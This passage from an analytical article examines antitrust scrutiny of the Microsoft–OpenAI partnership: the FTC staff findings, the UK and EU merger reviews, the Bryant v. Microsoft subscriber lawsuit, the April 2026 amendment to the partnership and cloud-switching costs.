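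Anthropic did accept other obligations. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied required AI developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it may reduce what the cloud company stands to lose. Some agreements also promised a cloud company parity, meaning treatment as good as other clouds received. A parity clause protects an investor from falling behind its competitors but still allows those competitors to sell the product. The staff disguised many details to protect trade secrets, so it is unclear which partnerships had such a clause.

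### What the authorities concluded

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the partnership under merger law, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had gained more control over OpenAI before judging the effects on competition. It began in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then rehired him. The authority suspected that Microsoft's part in his return meant Microsoft now controlled OpenAI's commercial policy.

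In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019. It thought this influence was now at a high level but still short of control, so there was no merger for it to review. It gave particular weight to changes the companies had announced in January 2025, which loosened their exclusive arrangement and reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing. Those changes may have helped the companies avoid a longer investigation.

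The authority was worried about the kind of harm in the insurer example. It thought Microsoft might restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's best models in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. It also recognized that such partnerships can increase innovation and efficiency. It never had to weigh these benefits against the possible harm, and it stressed that closing the case did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

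FTC staff had reported two months before. They used the agency's power to demand documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, and identified three risks:

- The partnerships could leave other AI developers with less access to computing power and skilled engineers.
- Exclusivity terms, spending commitments and technical barriers could make it harder for an AI developer to change clouds or use several.
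- Cloud companies could learn confidential details of their partners' models and finances, and use them to build competing products.

The staff called these "areas to watch" and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their report isn't an official position of the commission. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, partly dissented, joined by another commissioner (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

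In January 2024, the European Commission was also checking whether the partnership fell under its merger rules (Fortune, 2024). That June, its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but would ask other companies whether the exclusivity clauses harmed them.

The British and European reviews ended with decisions about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. A company can harm competition through an exclusive contract without controlling its partner, so neither decision settles whether this contract harmed competition.

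### Did Microsoft make ChatGPT more expensive?

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a California federal court on October 13, 2025. In *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they allege that Microsoft used its exclusive control over OpenAI's computing supply to restrict a competitor while it prepared its own Copilot products. They say this left OpenAI with less to sell, so subscribers paid too much for a slower and less capable service. They want damages for everyone who bought a subscription between November 30, 2022, and February 1, 2025.

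Their main evidence is a price cut. They say that Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing from Google in June 2025, and that OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by as much as 80 percent. They call this a "natural experiment" that shows how much the restriction had raised prices.

The June price cut is weak evidence that exclusivity had kept prices high, because other things changed too. The plaintiffs themselves say that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war months earlier, and that OpenAI was charging 136 to 200 times as much as competitors. OpenAI therefore had good reason to cut prices regardless of who supplied its computing. Microsoft had also replaced full exclusivity with a right of first refusal in January, so the change from one supplier to several didn't happen all at once in June.

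These plaintiffs also paid for monthly subscriptions, not tokens. One who canceled in June 2024 was paying $19.99 a month, and another was still paying $19.99 in October 2025, after the supposed end of the restriction. The plaintiffs can answer that subscribers were by then getting more for the same money, including new image features and better models. That may be true, but it makes the overcharge much harder to measure.

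Their claim that there was a shortage is better supported, because Altman's texts to Nadella in early 2023 confirm it. But the shortage doesn't prove that Microsoft caused it on purpose, and according to Nadella, Microsoft's own AI teams went short of machines so that OpenAI could have them.

Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2025, arguing that the theory "makes no economic sense", according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025). Microsoft has a point. It received about 20 percent of ChatGPT's revenue, so it would lose $4 a month for each $20 subscriber it drove away. If it made $10 a month from each new Copilot subscriber (an invented figure), more than four in ten of the people who left ChatGPT would have to switch to Copilot for Microsoft to come out ahead. Others might have gone to Google or stopped paying for a chatbot. Microsoft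 would also have reduced the value of its investment in OpenAI. The plan isn't impossible, but it would have been a strange risk to take in 2023, when Microsoft had just invested $10 billion.

At a hearing on April 9, 2026, Microsoft added that the alleged injury was indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The subscribers had paid OpenAI, so they would have to show both that Microsoft restricted computing power and that OpenAI raised its prices as a result. Microsoft also asked to send the dispute to private arbitration.

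Judge P. Casey Pitts later refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Part of the suit apparently survives. Pitts ruled before any trial, so the dismissal doesn't establish whether Microsoft withheld computing power.

The plaintiffs also wanted an order to stop Microsoft from restricting OpenAI's computing in the future. Two weeks after they sued, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which removed most of the reason for such an order.

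### What the April 2026 amendment changed

The amendment deals directly with only some of these concerns.

| Concern | Position since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other clouds can't sell OpenAI's models | Mostly resolved, although Azure still gets new products first |
| Other software companies can't license OpenAI's technology as Microsoft does | OpenAI may now license it to them, but has announced no such license |
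| Microsoft can limit OpenAI's computing | Mostly resolved in 2025; April also freed the API |
| OpenAI can't easily change clouds | Easier, but it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with its suppliers |
| Microsoft can use what it learns from OpenAI to compete with it | Largely unchanged, because Microsoft keeps its license |
| Large partnerships leave less computing for smaller developers | Not addressed |

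Microsoft's private comparison of its MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models illustrates the concern about confidential information, though the comparison may be within Microsoft's rights.

More sellers don't necessarily mean lower prices when they all sell the same model. Microsoft could cut prices the most, because it keeps everything its Azure customers pay, while Amazon presumably has to pass on much of what its customers pay to OpenAI. But Microsoft has little reason to do so while it is short of servers.

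Customers are more likely to benefit from being able to compare competing models on the same cloud. The insurer can now test GPT-6 Astra against Claude on AWS and switch between them without moving its records. If OpenAI raises its prices, the insurer and OpenAI's future customers have a credible alternative.

However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run these marketplaces, also develop their own models and invest in other developers. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has invested in Anthropic. Amazon earns something whether the insurer picks OpenAI or Anthropic, so it has little reason to keep either off Bedrock, but also less reason to push them into a price war. A new developer without a large cloud investor would have to sell through companies that profit from its competitors. The concern about Anthropic is smaller than the size of the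 investments suggests, because Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares, according to FTC staff.

Without a cap, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could also have distorted competition. OpenAI owes them on sales through AWS but not on sales Microsoft makes itself, so they would have worked like a tax on Azure's competitors. The payments are capped, which removes most of this effect because OpenAI will probably reach the cap whichever cloud its customers use.

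Without sales figures from AWS, it is impossible to tell how many customers have left Azure since April. Azure's faster growth suggests that AWS's gain didn't come mainly from taking business away from Azure.

### Other reasons to stay on Azure

Customers who want to leave Azure may face a different obstacle, the price of running Microsoft's other software elsewhere. This is the main subject of the FTC's wider investigation, which began near the end of the Biden administration. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), the agency sent legally binding demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors early in 2026. It wanted evidence that Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds, and also asked about Microsoft building AI into those products. Microsoft has loosened some licensing rules and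 says technical differences explain some of the remaining problems.

About a third of the questions in the FTC's earlier demand to Microsoft itself concerned AI. They reflected a worry that Microsoft had canceled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, which would have left customers with one fewer competitor to choose from. That worry has probably eased now that Microsoft sells its own MAI models. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint, reached a settlement or closed the investigation.

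The UK authority is also investigating Microsoft's business software. In October, Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported its concern that Microsoft makes switching too difficult. Nine days later, Woollacott (2026), in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*, described a survey in which US technology managers said they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees. Managers have an interest in complaining about what they pay, so the survey doesn't show how many would move. But if running Windows on AWS costs the insurer an extra $250,000 a year, it will stay on Azure even though AWS now sells OpenAI's models and charges $200,000 less for storage.
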